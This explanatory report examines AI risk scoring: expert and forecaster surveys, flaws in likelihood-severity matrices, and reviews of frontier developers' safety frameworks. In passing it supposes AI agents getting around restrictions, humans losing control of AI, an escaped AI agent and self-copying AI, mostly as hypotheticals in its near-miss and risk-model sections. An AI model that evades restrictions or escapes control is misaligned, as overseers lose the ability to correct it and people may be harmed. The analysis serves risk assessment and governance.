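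### Do other surveys agree?

The MIT researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is reasonable agreement for such a difficult subject, but a tenfold difference would move a risk up or down one or two of the UK's likelihood bands.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. These are hard to compare with the survey because one tournament defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. Part of the gap may also come from who answered, since earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The MIT researchers chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to separate 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that people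 who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Officials also give high estimates. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI. Losing control of AI is a different outcome from a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, so this result doesn't confirm the MIT figures. The officials may not have had better evidence either, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that a key finding of the survey was that the government cannot verify what frontier AI companies claim.

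People can agree on what to do without agreeing on likelihood. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the same practitioners put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The 350 foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, but agreed that nobody was prepared to govern it. An assessor could not use any of these shared views to choose a likelihood band.

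Large companies appear to have different priorities from the MIT panel. *Unmitigated?* found no relationship between the risks they acknowledge and the experts' severity ratings. In the scenario with mitigations, the rank correlation was −0.26, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.20. This is weak evidence about likelihood, though. A company may mention a risk on its lawyers' advice, or leave one out because the harm would fall on other people.

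### Accuracy and repeatability

Nobody can fully check the MIT forecasts until 2030, and even then a single outcome would prove little. If the experts gave a risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then and it does not cause one, their estimate may still have been right. The MIT researchers describe the figures as a summary of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

Repeatability is easier to test. Two panels could rate the same written scenarios without contact, and researchers could count how often they chose the same band. A single Delphi panel cannot show repeatability, because its members see one another's answers before they revise their own. If they agree in the last round, they could have learned from each other's evidence or just shifted towards the majority view.

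The MIT survey includes a partial check, because the researchers also asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. The results need not match, because the two questions measure different things and only people with expertise in a risk rated its severity. Still, a manager who used only the list of concerns would give overreliance a considerably higher priority than one who used only the severity ratings.

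In the cybersecurity workshop run by Murray and colleagues, the two discussion groups gave widely different estimates of a criminal gang's chance of success. Both estimates would fall in the top likelihood band of the UK matrix, so the groups would have given the same likelihood rating. Wide bands help in such cases, but not when estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, as those of human and simulated experts did in the later ransomware study.

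### Is a rough judgement better than an unstated one?

Supporters of scoring can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an unstated estimate is worse, because nobody can challenge it or revise it after an incident.

This reply is strongest when an estimate is far from the relevant limit. Even the lowest tournament figure, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030, would be one in 100,000 a year if spread over a decade. That is ten times the most lenient industry limit Koessler and colleagues found for an accident killing 1,000 people, and 800 million deaths would be far worse. Even if forecasters had overestimated the risk fivefold, it would still exceed that limit. The MIT figures are higher, but they include financial and political catastrophes, so they can't fairly be compared with a limit for deaths.

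The reply is weaker when the choice is between similar options. The top three risks in the MIT survey tie at 3.49, so the ratings do not show which one to fund first. A developer also cannot use the ratings to decide whether to release a particular model, since they describe AI as a whole. A capability test at least gives different results for different models.

MIT's public summary of its figures, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also leaves out some of the paper's warnings. In the paper, the researchers call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. On the summary page, MIT writes that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe and that most risk frameworks would consider such a probability intolerable.

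A stated judgement is therefore better than an unstated one if it comes with the scenario, the spread of answers and the reasons for them. A single matrix cell leaves out most of that. Publishing the 100-point distribution would take little more space and would let critics see whether the experts disagreed about the ordinary outcome or only about the extremes.

### Data that would settle the matter

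Some of the missing evidence could become available within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in May and June 2026 that asked forecasters about major events and smaller ones, including a smaller-scale AI harm event and financial losses from cybercrime. For many questions, forecasters also considered particular scenarios of AI progress, which helps distinguish the risk due to rapid progress from the risk that would exist anyway.

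Smaller events happen often enough to show whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate. If they give a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events in a year, about five should happen. If only one does, the forecasters are probably too pessimistic, and if 15 do, they are much too optimistic. Accurate forecasts would support scoring the likelihood of risks of that size, but they would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, which may happen in ways that smaller incidents do not.

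Counts of incidents and near misses would help experts estimate the likelihood of rare, severe AI harms. Suppose a regulator records 400 cases in a year of AI agents getting around a restriction, and four of them cause real damage. If one damaging case in 50 would become a national emergency, the expected rate is 0.08 emergencies a year, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one emergency over five years. The first two numbers are counts, but experts would still have to judge the one-in-50 figure. That is a much narrower judgement than how likely an AI emergency is, and they could revise it as more damaging cases occurred.

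The regulator would also need to know how much companies use AI agents. If near misses double while use grows fourfold, each agent has become safer, even though the country faces more incidents overall. A new law that makes companies report more cases would also raise the count without any change in risk. The near-miss reporting that the UK's Cabinet Office is considering would be far more useful for estimating likelihood if companies also had to report hours of use and use the same definition of a near miss.

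## Do severity bands and multiplied scores keep the information that decisions need?

Even with good data on near misses, assessors can lose much of what they know when they turn an estimate into bands and the bands into a score. Supporters of numerical risk models see this as a reason to abandon the matrix. Its defenders think careful design can keep the loss small enough for most decisions.

The UK's National Risk Register is a useful test case because it publishes the limits of its bands. The incidents below are invented. "Expected deaths" means the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen.

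### Very different risks in one cell

The UK government's highest severity band for deaths is "over 1,000". Suppose officials estimate that an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers has a 6% chance of killing 1,100 people within two years, and that an AI-designed virus has a 24% chance of killing a million. Both likelihoods fall in the 5–25% band, so if deaths determined severity, the two risks would share a cell of the matrix, even though the expected deaths are 66 for the attack and 240,000 for the virus.

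Critics call this range compression. The compression is modest if both bands have upper and lower limits. The UK bands rise about fivefold at each step, so expected deaths within a cell can differ by up to about 25-fold. Here they differ by more than 3,600-fold, mostly because of the missing upper limit. Oil companies have the same problem with financial losses. In a summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel describe a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million, which would put a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss in the same band.

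The lowest likelihood band, "under 0.2%", is also very wide. It covers both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people, although the expected deaths differ a thousandfold.

More severity bands would help, and seven more fivefold bands would be enough to cover the death of everyone in the UK. A minister deciding whether to spend more on preventing the hospital attack or the virus would need these extra bands, though emergency planners may not if any event with more than 1,000 deaths would already overwhelm local services.

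### When the smaller risk gets the higher score

The UK register plots its risks without multiplying the category numbers. Many organisations do multiply them, including the NHS bodies whose scales run from 1 to 25. Applying their method to the UK bands can put two risks in the wrong order:

| Invented risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
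| An AI ambulance dispatcher fails | 6% | 300 | 18 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| An AI system sets wrong drug doses nationwide | 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The dosing error has 22 times as many expected deaths but the lower score. The order is also sensitive to small changes. If officials revised the chance of the dosing error from 4% to 5.1%, its score would jump to 20. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel similarly found that small changes to the boundaries between bands could reorder the risks.

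The reversal happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For example, 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 both equal 8, but 4 × 4 is larger than 3 × 5. Multiplication therefore gives higher scores to risks with middling ratings on both axes. As likelihood falls from 5 to 1 and severity rises from 1 to 5, the scores run 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. A very rare catastrophe gets the same score as a common event that kills a few people, and on the NHS bodies' scale a 5 is only "moderate".

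For logarithmic bands like these, adding the numbers, as the International Maritime Organization's shipping matrix does, works better than multiplying them. The dispatcher and the dosing error would then tie at 8. With one more severity band, for 5,001–25,000 deaths, the dosing error would score 9 and rank first. Addition can still reverse risks that are one point apart. If every band spans exactly a factor of five, though, the lower-scoring risk can have at most five times the expected deaths of the other, and risks two points apart are always in the right order. Car makers already add ratings under the safety standard ISO 26262, which sums the ranks of three logarithmic scales (Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*).

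Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such errors are general. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, a matrix can rank risks worse than chance would. An AI risk register that lists both daily chatbot mistakes and improbable catastrophes largely fits this pattern. Cox still recommended using matrices, with caution and with the judgements behind them explained, while Krisper would replace them with numerical methods.

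### What a third factor does

NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", each rated from 1 to 4, to get a score from 1 to 64. Observability is high when a hazard is hard to detect or predict. This scoring allows another kind of reversal.

Suppose a model could delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records. The team rates the likelihood very low (1), the severity at the maximum because the loss is instant and permanent (4), and the observability at the minimum because the loss would be obvious and confined to one place (1). The score is 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. A shop's chatbot that occasionally quotes wrong prices might get a 2 for each factor, for a score of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

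Without the third factor, both hazards would score 4. The chatbot scores twice as high only because its errors are harder to observe. But noticing the deletion would not restore the records. Krisper objects to scores that include detection because being able to see a hazard does not make it less severe.

Detection reduces risk if it lets someone stop a fault before it causes harm. The team can then lower the likelihood rating, but if it also lowers the observability rating, it counts the same benefit twice. Krisper notes that many methods leave out a control factor because changes to probability or severity can represent it. In their template, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA credit a hidden watermark with making disinformation easier to detect. The watermark would protect readers only if somebody checked for it and acted on the result.

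Adding the three ratings would not entirely solve the problem. Under ISO 26262, a hazard with the highest severity still falls in the lowest class if drivers are rarely exposed to it and can easily control it. Radiotherapy teams have similar difficulties with multiplied scores. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, but warns that the resulting score can give too much weight to middling ratings, particularly when a hazard is severe but rare.

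*CORTEX* (2025) combines an amplified product of likelihood and severity with five modifiers and gives results to three decimal places, such as 0.543 for "Human-AI escalation failures" and 0.512 for hostile use of AI against infrastructure. Its uncertainty simulation varies likelihood and severity by only 10% either way. Murray and colleagues' estimates of losses from AI-enabled ransomware covered a 200-fold range. With errors anywhere near that size, a difference of 0.03 between two scores would not show which risk is greater.

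### Three ways to limit the damage

Defenders of matrices can point to logarithmic bands, a rule that severe harms always get a closer look, and using the rating only for screening. AI documents include these features to different extents:

| Scale | Logarithmic bands | Protection for severe risks | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government's AI grid | No; severity is in words | Major and Severe harms never rate Low | Decides whether a full assessment follows |
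| NVIDIA's hazard score | No | None in the score; a separate preliminary rating sets the level of approval | Helps engineers choose safeguards |
| Workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues | Yes; likelihood levels fall by orders of magnitude | Teams choose the highest reasonable estimate | Informs decision-makers |
| Cohere's table of harms | No; both ratings are in words | None, but severity has its own column | Does not determine release |

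None of the four has all three features. The EU's Code of Practice permits a matrix without prescribing any of them.

Logarithmic bands preserve the most information. The workbook has nine likelihood levels, from odds of between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, so it separates a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance from one with a 1 in a million chance. Its six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, are still coarse, since one death and the death of everyone alive differ by almost ten powers of ten. Assessors can partly compensate by giving one scenario several combinations of severity and likelihood and logging the reasons for each. The workbook also produces a matrix that counts the scenarios in each cell, so a reader can see how many share a cell and then look up how they differ.

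Choosing the highest reasonable estimate protects against complacency but can distort a ranking. If experts put the likelihood of one risk at 1–2% and another at 0.1–10%, the register lists them at 2% and 10%. The second figure is higher mainly because the experts know less about that risk.

Readers also have to understand the bands. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this with 1,273 people in the UK, using the national register's likelihood bands. They told everyone that each level was five times the one before. People who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 averaged 10.4. Multiplying the second set of labels also makes sense. The dispatcher would score 125 × 125 and the dosing error 25 × 625, which are equal, so the false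 ranking would disappear.

**A rule for severe harms** deals with rare catastrophes that multiplication pushes down the list, but it conflicts with part of Cox's mathematics. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that Cox set three conditions for a consistent grid. Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one, a small change must not move a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get the same rating as far as possible. A grid can meet these conditions only if every cell in its lowest likelihood band has the lowest rating, however severe the harm.

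This is because the lowest band extends down to zero. Some severe harms in it are so improbable that their expected damage is tiny, and Cox's conditions require rating them like other tiny risks. The Australian grid instead rates a rare, severe harm Medium. This breaks the theorem's conditions, but it is the better choice for a screening tool. If the harm turns out to be practically impossible, the agency has wasted some time on an assessment. If the officer had rated it Low and underestimated the likelihood, perhaps nobody would have looked at it again.

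**Using the rating only for screening** makes many reversals harmless. On the NHS bodies' scale, 15 and 16 are both "extreme", so the dispatcher and the dosing error would both get attention and their order would hardly matter. But a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance would score 5, and a manager who examined only high and extreme risks would miss it. Screening therefore also needs the rule for severe harms. Manual correction is less reliable because someone has to notice the error first. HighBond's *Assigning risk score*, a help page for risk-register software, says users can adjust a calculated score.

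*AI Harmonics* (2025) offers another defence of simple categories, citing research on cyber and operational risk in which ordered scales produced reproducible priorities when numerical data were scarce. Its own method uses a risk's average rank and does not need exact amounts of harm. Reproducible priorities help a regulator that wants two offices to treat the same case alike. But the offices can agree on the wrong priorities, since every office that multiplied the UK category numbers would rank the dispatcher above the dosing error.

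A more ambitious fix keeps the grid but doesn't have assessors choose a single severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a method for hazard warnings that starts from a forecast of how likely different severities are. An AI developer could do something similar with experts' estimates, like those in the MIT survey, but it would need much of the information a numerical risk model requires.

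### Are expected deaths the right measure?

The case against the matrix so far depends on treating expected deaths as the correct answer. The formula "risk = probability × impact" is disputed for catastrophes, and Eight to Late points out that people usually adopt it without justifying it.

A one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which by that measure is worse than an accident that is certain to kill 5,000. Some people would reject this conclusion because nobody can check a one in a million estimate, and the comparison would reverse if the estimate were ten times too high. Others would say that the measure gives extinction too little weight, because a country can recover from an accident that kills 5,000 people but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. However, if catastrophes are given extra weight, money may go to preventing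 them when it would have saved more lives, on average, if spent on preventing ordinary accidents.

There is slight evidence that the public cares more about severity than likelihood. In an earlier experiment, Sutherland and colleagues asked 1,426 people whether a council should reduce a flood's likelihood or its severity by one band, at the same cost. On a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always severity), the average was 0.09. But the severity bands had only verbal labels, so people may not have seen the two reductions as equal.

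Two of the examples hardly depend on this dispute. The virus is both more likely and more deadly than the hospital attack, so no sensible measure would rate them the same. The dosing error is slightly less likely than the dispatcher failure but would kill 33 times as many people. Someone would rank it lower only if they cared very little about deaths beyond the first few hundred. The NVIDIA example is different because the company's severity rating leaves out how many people are hurt. Deciding whether the lost records should rank above the wrong prices requires judging the harms themselves.

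The choice of measure matters more when a developer is deciding how much to spend on guarding against a very unlikely catastrophe. A developer that gives such events extra weight should state how much in its risk acceptance criteria, because neither a multiplied score nor an expected death count would show it.

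## How reviewers have judged the rigour of AI risk scoring

A developer needs acceptance criteria to state how much extra weight it gives to catastrophes. Reviewers of the published frameworks and assessments have found few criteria that an outsider could check, and the arithmetic of risk scores is rarely their main concern.

Reviewers complain that some assessments don't estimate likelihood at all, that others estimate it without evidence, and that others give estimates that may be sound but don't affect any decision. A matrix would fix only the first problem, because nobody can place a risk on it without choosing a likelihood. An assessor can still guess that likelihood, and a manager can still release the product regardless of the result.

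### The reviews and their authors

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI. They marked twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and published a reason for each of the 780 marks. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Weighted averages of the marks give scores in four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

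*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, step by step, with international standards such as ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, without grading them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also by Ziosi and colleagues, reviews the literature on each step of risk management and lists unresolved questions.

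These three verdicts are not independent. Siméon Campos worked on both the SaferAI evaluation and the comparison with standards, and Henry Papadatos worked on both the evaluation and *Open Problems*. The 65 criteria also come from a framework that Campos, Papadatos and others had proposed earlier. That framework starts from a numerical limit on risk, so a developer that leaves out such limits will lose marks even if it did so because it thinks they are worthless.

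The criteria that explicitly require numbers make up only about 9% of the total score under the published weights. The median developer scored 18%, so full marks on all of those criteria would have raised its score to 27% at most.

### Assessments with no likelihood

US federal agencies that protect critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments and found that none measured both how much harm a risk could do and how likely that harm was.

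Sixteen of the agencies' 17 assessments considered potential risks, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. But an official could not have used the assessments to decide whether to deal first with an AI fault that stops a pump every month or with a rare attack that could contaminate a city's water.

Guidance from the Department of Homeland Security was partly to blame. GAO noted in its audit summary that the guidance did not tell agencies to fully measure likelihood or severity. The department accepted a recommendation to update it quickly. A compulsory matrix would have exposed the gap much sooner. Australian officials using their government's AI assessment tool, for example, must choose a likelihood for each risk to complete it.

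Frontier developers more often describe severity and leave out likelihood. In one of the more precise descriptions, xAI says it wants to prevent misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI likewise defines severe harm in deaths and dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives both companies 50% for describing the harm they will not tolerate, and Meta 75% for listing a catastrophic outcome in each area it covers. But none of the three gives the probability at which the risk becomes too high. All twelve developers scored 0% on the criterion for setting a limit that combines a numerical probability with a numerical severity.

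Google DeepMind did worse on describing the harm. Its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the framework defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company says it attaches no acceptance criteria to its thresholds because they are exploratory. This is candid, but a reader cannot tell how much of this risk the company would accept.

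Cohere handles unknown likelihoods differently. It leaves some risks out of its framework, including nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself, because it considers the studies of their likelihood too immature. The evidence is poor, as Cohere says, but leaving a risk out has the same practical effect as rating it negligible, and poor evidence does not justify that rating either. Cohere could have listed these risks with a severity rating and "likelihood unknown", so that readers could see what it had set aside.

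### Estimates without evidence

Cohere and NVIDIA do rate the likelihood of other risks, and the evaluation credits them for this. The table gives the twelve developers' overall scores and their scores for risk analysis and evaluation, setting a risk tolerance (called a risk threshold in other documents), and ranking risks by severity and probability.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance | Ranking by severity and probability |
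|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
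| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% | 75% |

Cohere ranks last overall but first on ranking by severity and probability, the criterion closest to what a likelihood-severity matrix does. That criterion is worth only 0.6% of the total, so Cohere's 75% adds less than half a percentage point to its overall score. The low overall scores are therefore almost no evidence for or against rating likelihood and severity. They mostly reflect other gaps, such as missing audits and vague safeguards.

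A good mark in that column does not show that a scoring method works either, because the SaferAI reviewers acknowledge that their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. For example, they praise NVIDIA for breaking severity down and for adding "observability", which they think shows nuance. But NVIDIA's severity rating leaves out how many people are hurt, and the observability factor can rank wrong prices at a shop above lost records at a hospital.

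The reviewers are more critical of NVIDIA's evidence. NVIDIA rates each hazard's frequency, duration and detectability, but they could not see how it arrives at the ratings. They gave it 0% for its risk modelling method, the same score as Cohere, and want each rating to come from a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. If a team rated the frequency of a data leak "low", a critic could use such an account to see whether the team had counted past leaks, tested the model or simply expected its filter to work.

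The larger developers, by contrast, run many tests but rarely explain what the results mean for the likelihood or severity of harm. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that developers often set thresholds without explicitly mapping them to likelihoods or consequences. They also found that when developers analyse risks with several methods, such as capability tests and threat scenarios, they often leave unclear how they combine the results. Suppose a model passes 60% of a set of hacking exercises, but outside experts say it would not help a competent criminal. A reader of the framework would not know which finding counts for more, or what rating the two would produce together.

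The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk. Better documentation of how test results are converted into ratings would show people where the ratings depend on guesswork, but it would not close this gap.

Nobody has a settled method for the mapping. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues ask how risk models can capture how risks interact when some have hardly any history. Assessors also need a way to combine test scores, usage data, incident reports and "uplift studies", which measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm, and to present the result so that a manager can use it without losing sight of the uncertainty. For instance, a power failure could follow from a criminal's attack, an escaped AI agent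 or an ordinary fault in a control system. Each needs a different safeguard, but a single rating of "unlikely" would cover all three.

Ziosi and colleagues describe the matrix as a common technique and do not reject it, but they object that there is little guidance on using it, or any other format, for frontier AI. The EU's Code of Practice gives example formats but does not explain how to represent uncertainty accurately in them. Ziosi and colleagues also found publications that reported risk measures with little or no explanation of how the measures were derived.

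### Borrowed methods and narrow AI

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggested how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could use them. They included the matrix as a way to evaluate risks that a company had already identified and analysed. Two years later, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues cited that review and concluded that researchers had still done little to explore how well such techniques apply to frontier AI.

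Ziosi and colleagues judge that ISO/IEC 23894 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A standard that starts from a system's intended use gives the developer of a general-purpose model little help in estimating likelihood. That developer may not know whether a customer will use the model for hiring, medical advice or writing code, and the likelihood of harm is different in each case. A retailer with a hiring model, by contrast, can count how many women the model shortlists.

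ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar medical device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect the hazards. AI developers also rely on comparisons with earlier or similar models, but Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues could not tell whether developers examine the differences this systematically. If they did, the claim that a model is "no riskier than the last model" would be much stronger, because the developer would have to list what had changed and explain why each change was harmless.

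The general standards could also borrow from frontier AI frameworks. Some developers run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous ability and carry out a full assessment only if they find any. The general standards rarely include such triggers. A company with hundreds of AI systems could use them to decide which entries in its risk register need a proper estimate of likelihood.

### Estimates that decide nothing

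NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver share the lowest score for setting a risk tolerance. NVIDIA and Cohere rate likelihood and severity most openly, publishing methods or ratings, but neither states the rating at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests an easy fix for NVIDIA. The company already scores each hazard from 1 to 64 before and after safeguards, so it could announce a maximum for the score after safeguards. The reviewers add that NVIDIA would have to justify this maximum, since a score out of 64 is abstract. They would prefer a limit such as a given probability of a given number of deaths. That would be better, because a maximum score would still not account for how many people a hazard hurts.

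Developers are much better at describing who decides on a release than how much risk would change the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or stopping a release, the strongest result on decision-making. Because most have not written down that level of risk, an executive could follow every step correctly and still approve almost any release.

Some frameworks use the same level names for different kinds of risk. Anthropic had numbered thresholds for both weapons and AI research, and OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" in several areas. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found it unclear whether levels with the same name correspond to equal combinations of severity and probability. If they do not, a company that treats two "High" risks alike spends too little of its safety budget on the larger one.

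A company can also remove a threshold before it has any effect. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which the company had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to the SaferAI evaluation. Google DeepMind made a smaller change to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the later one refers only to "historical rates". Both changes make it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, though neither proves that the company became less careful in practice.

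Public bodies have a simpler version of the same problem. FedScoop reported that most of the US agencies listed safeguards for AI in their sectors without connecting them to particular risks. An agency that did this could not have used even a perfect estimate of likelihood to decide which safeguards to strengthen.

Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than the lack of evidence. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues classify each question by what makes it hard to resolve. They attribute the difficulty of building complete risk models to a lack of scientific consensus, but they class the uneven use of acceptance criteria as a shortcoming in implementation, because industries such as aviation already apply consistent ones. A developer can fairly say that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, but it should still be able to say what it would do if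 the estimate were 5%.

In the evaluation, a developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. The governance practices already exist, but most companies have not adopted them. Developers have much less to copy for risk analysis, and the reviewers think some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

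Combining several risks into an overall judgement is one of the harder parts of risk scoring. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers usually accept or reject risks one at a time and leave the overall judgement implicit. The researchers also think it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Australian government's rule uses the highest individual rating as the overall rating, so a model with one high risk gets the same rating as a model with eight. This would make the rule less suitable for a final decision on a general-purpose model than for screening.

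An estimate can also come too late to be useful. Developers often use their most advanced models internally before release, and some researchers suspect that procedures for approving this use are largely absent. If a company scores a risk only before public release, its staff may have been exposed to that risk, or created it, months earlier.

### How much the marks can bear

The SaferAI evaluation is open to a criticism also made of risk scores. Its reviewers turn verbal judgements such as "partially addressed" into numbers and average them, although nobody has shown that the step from 25% to 50% is worth as much as the step from 50% to 75%. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. For example, if Google DeepMind had described a management risk committee as fully as G42 did, its overall score would have risen by 1.4 points, roughly to Meta's level.

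Other reviewers also rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a broader range of evidence than SaferAI, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. SaferAI counted only written commitments in the frameworks, and Meta's were more explicit than Google DeepMind's about risk modelling and monitoring after release. The difference in scores is reasonable, but it means that neither set is a suitable measure of how safe a company is.

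The SaferAI reviewers tried to make their marks checkable. Two of them reviewed every score for consistency, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. As with a Delphi panel, agreement after discussion does not show that a separate team would have given the same marks. The published reasons make the marks easier to check, because a reader who disputes one can look up the passage behind it. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the scoring.

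Written commitments can be misleading because a company may do careful work that it does not publish, or fail to keep a promise that it does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share test results. Findings about what all twelve documents leave out are the most likely to remain valid despite these problems, because even if a company has a secret numerical limit on risk, nobody outside can hold it to that limit.

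Some of the marks are also out of date, because the reviewers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. The new policy requires regular risk reports, which might earn Anthropic a better mark for estimating risk. But it sets no numerical limit, so the main finding about risk tolerance would stand.

### Reasons for staying vague

Developers have arguments for flexible wording. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites them for the view that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a rating of "high" automatically stops a project worth billions, the people choosing the rating have a strong reason to settle on "medium". A flexible rule removes some of that pressure and may produce more honest estimates.

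The reviewers accept that flexibility suits a framework meant to help a company learn, but they object to it when regulators and the public use the same document to hold the company to account. One possible compromise is to let staff revise their likelihood estimates freely but keep the limit for those estimates fixed until the board publishes a reason for changing it. People could still skew an estimate to fit the limit, so someone independent would have to check the estimates.

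California's SB-53 may push companies towards vagueness. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although lawyers do not yet know exactly what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to fine than one that promises to keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below 1%, because the second promise gives the state something to test.

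Outside auditors could reduce this advantage by checking what a company does, even when its promises are loosely worded, but few developers have committed to such audits. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 called for a third party to review, roughly once a year, only whether the company had followed its procedures. Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk assessment and sent it to the right people without checking whether the risk was as low as the company claimed.
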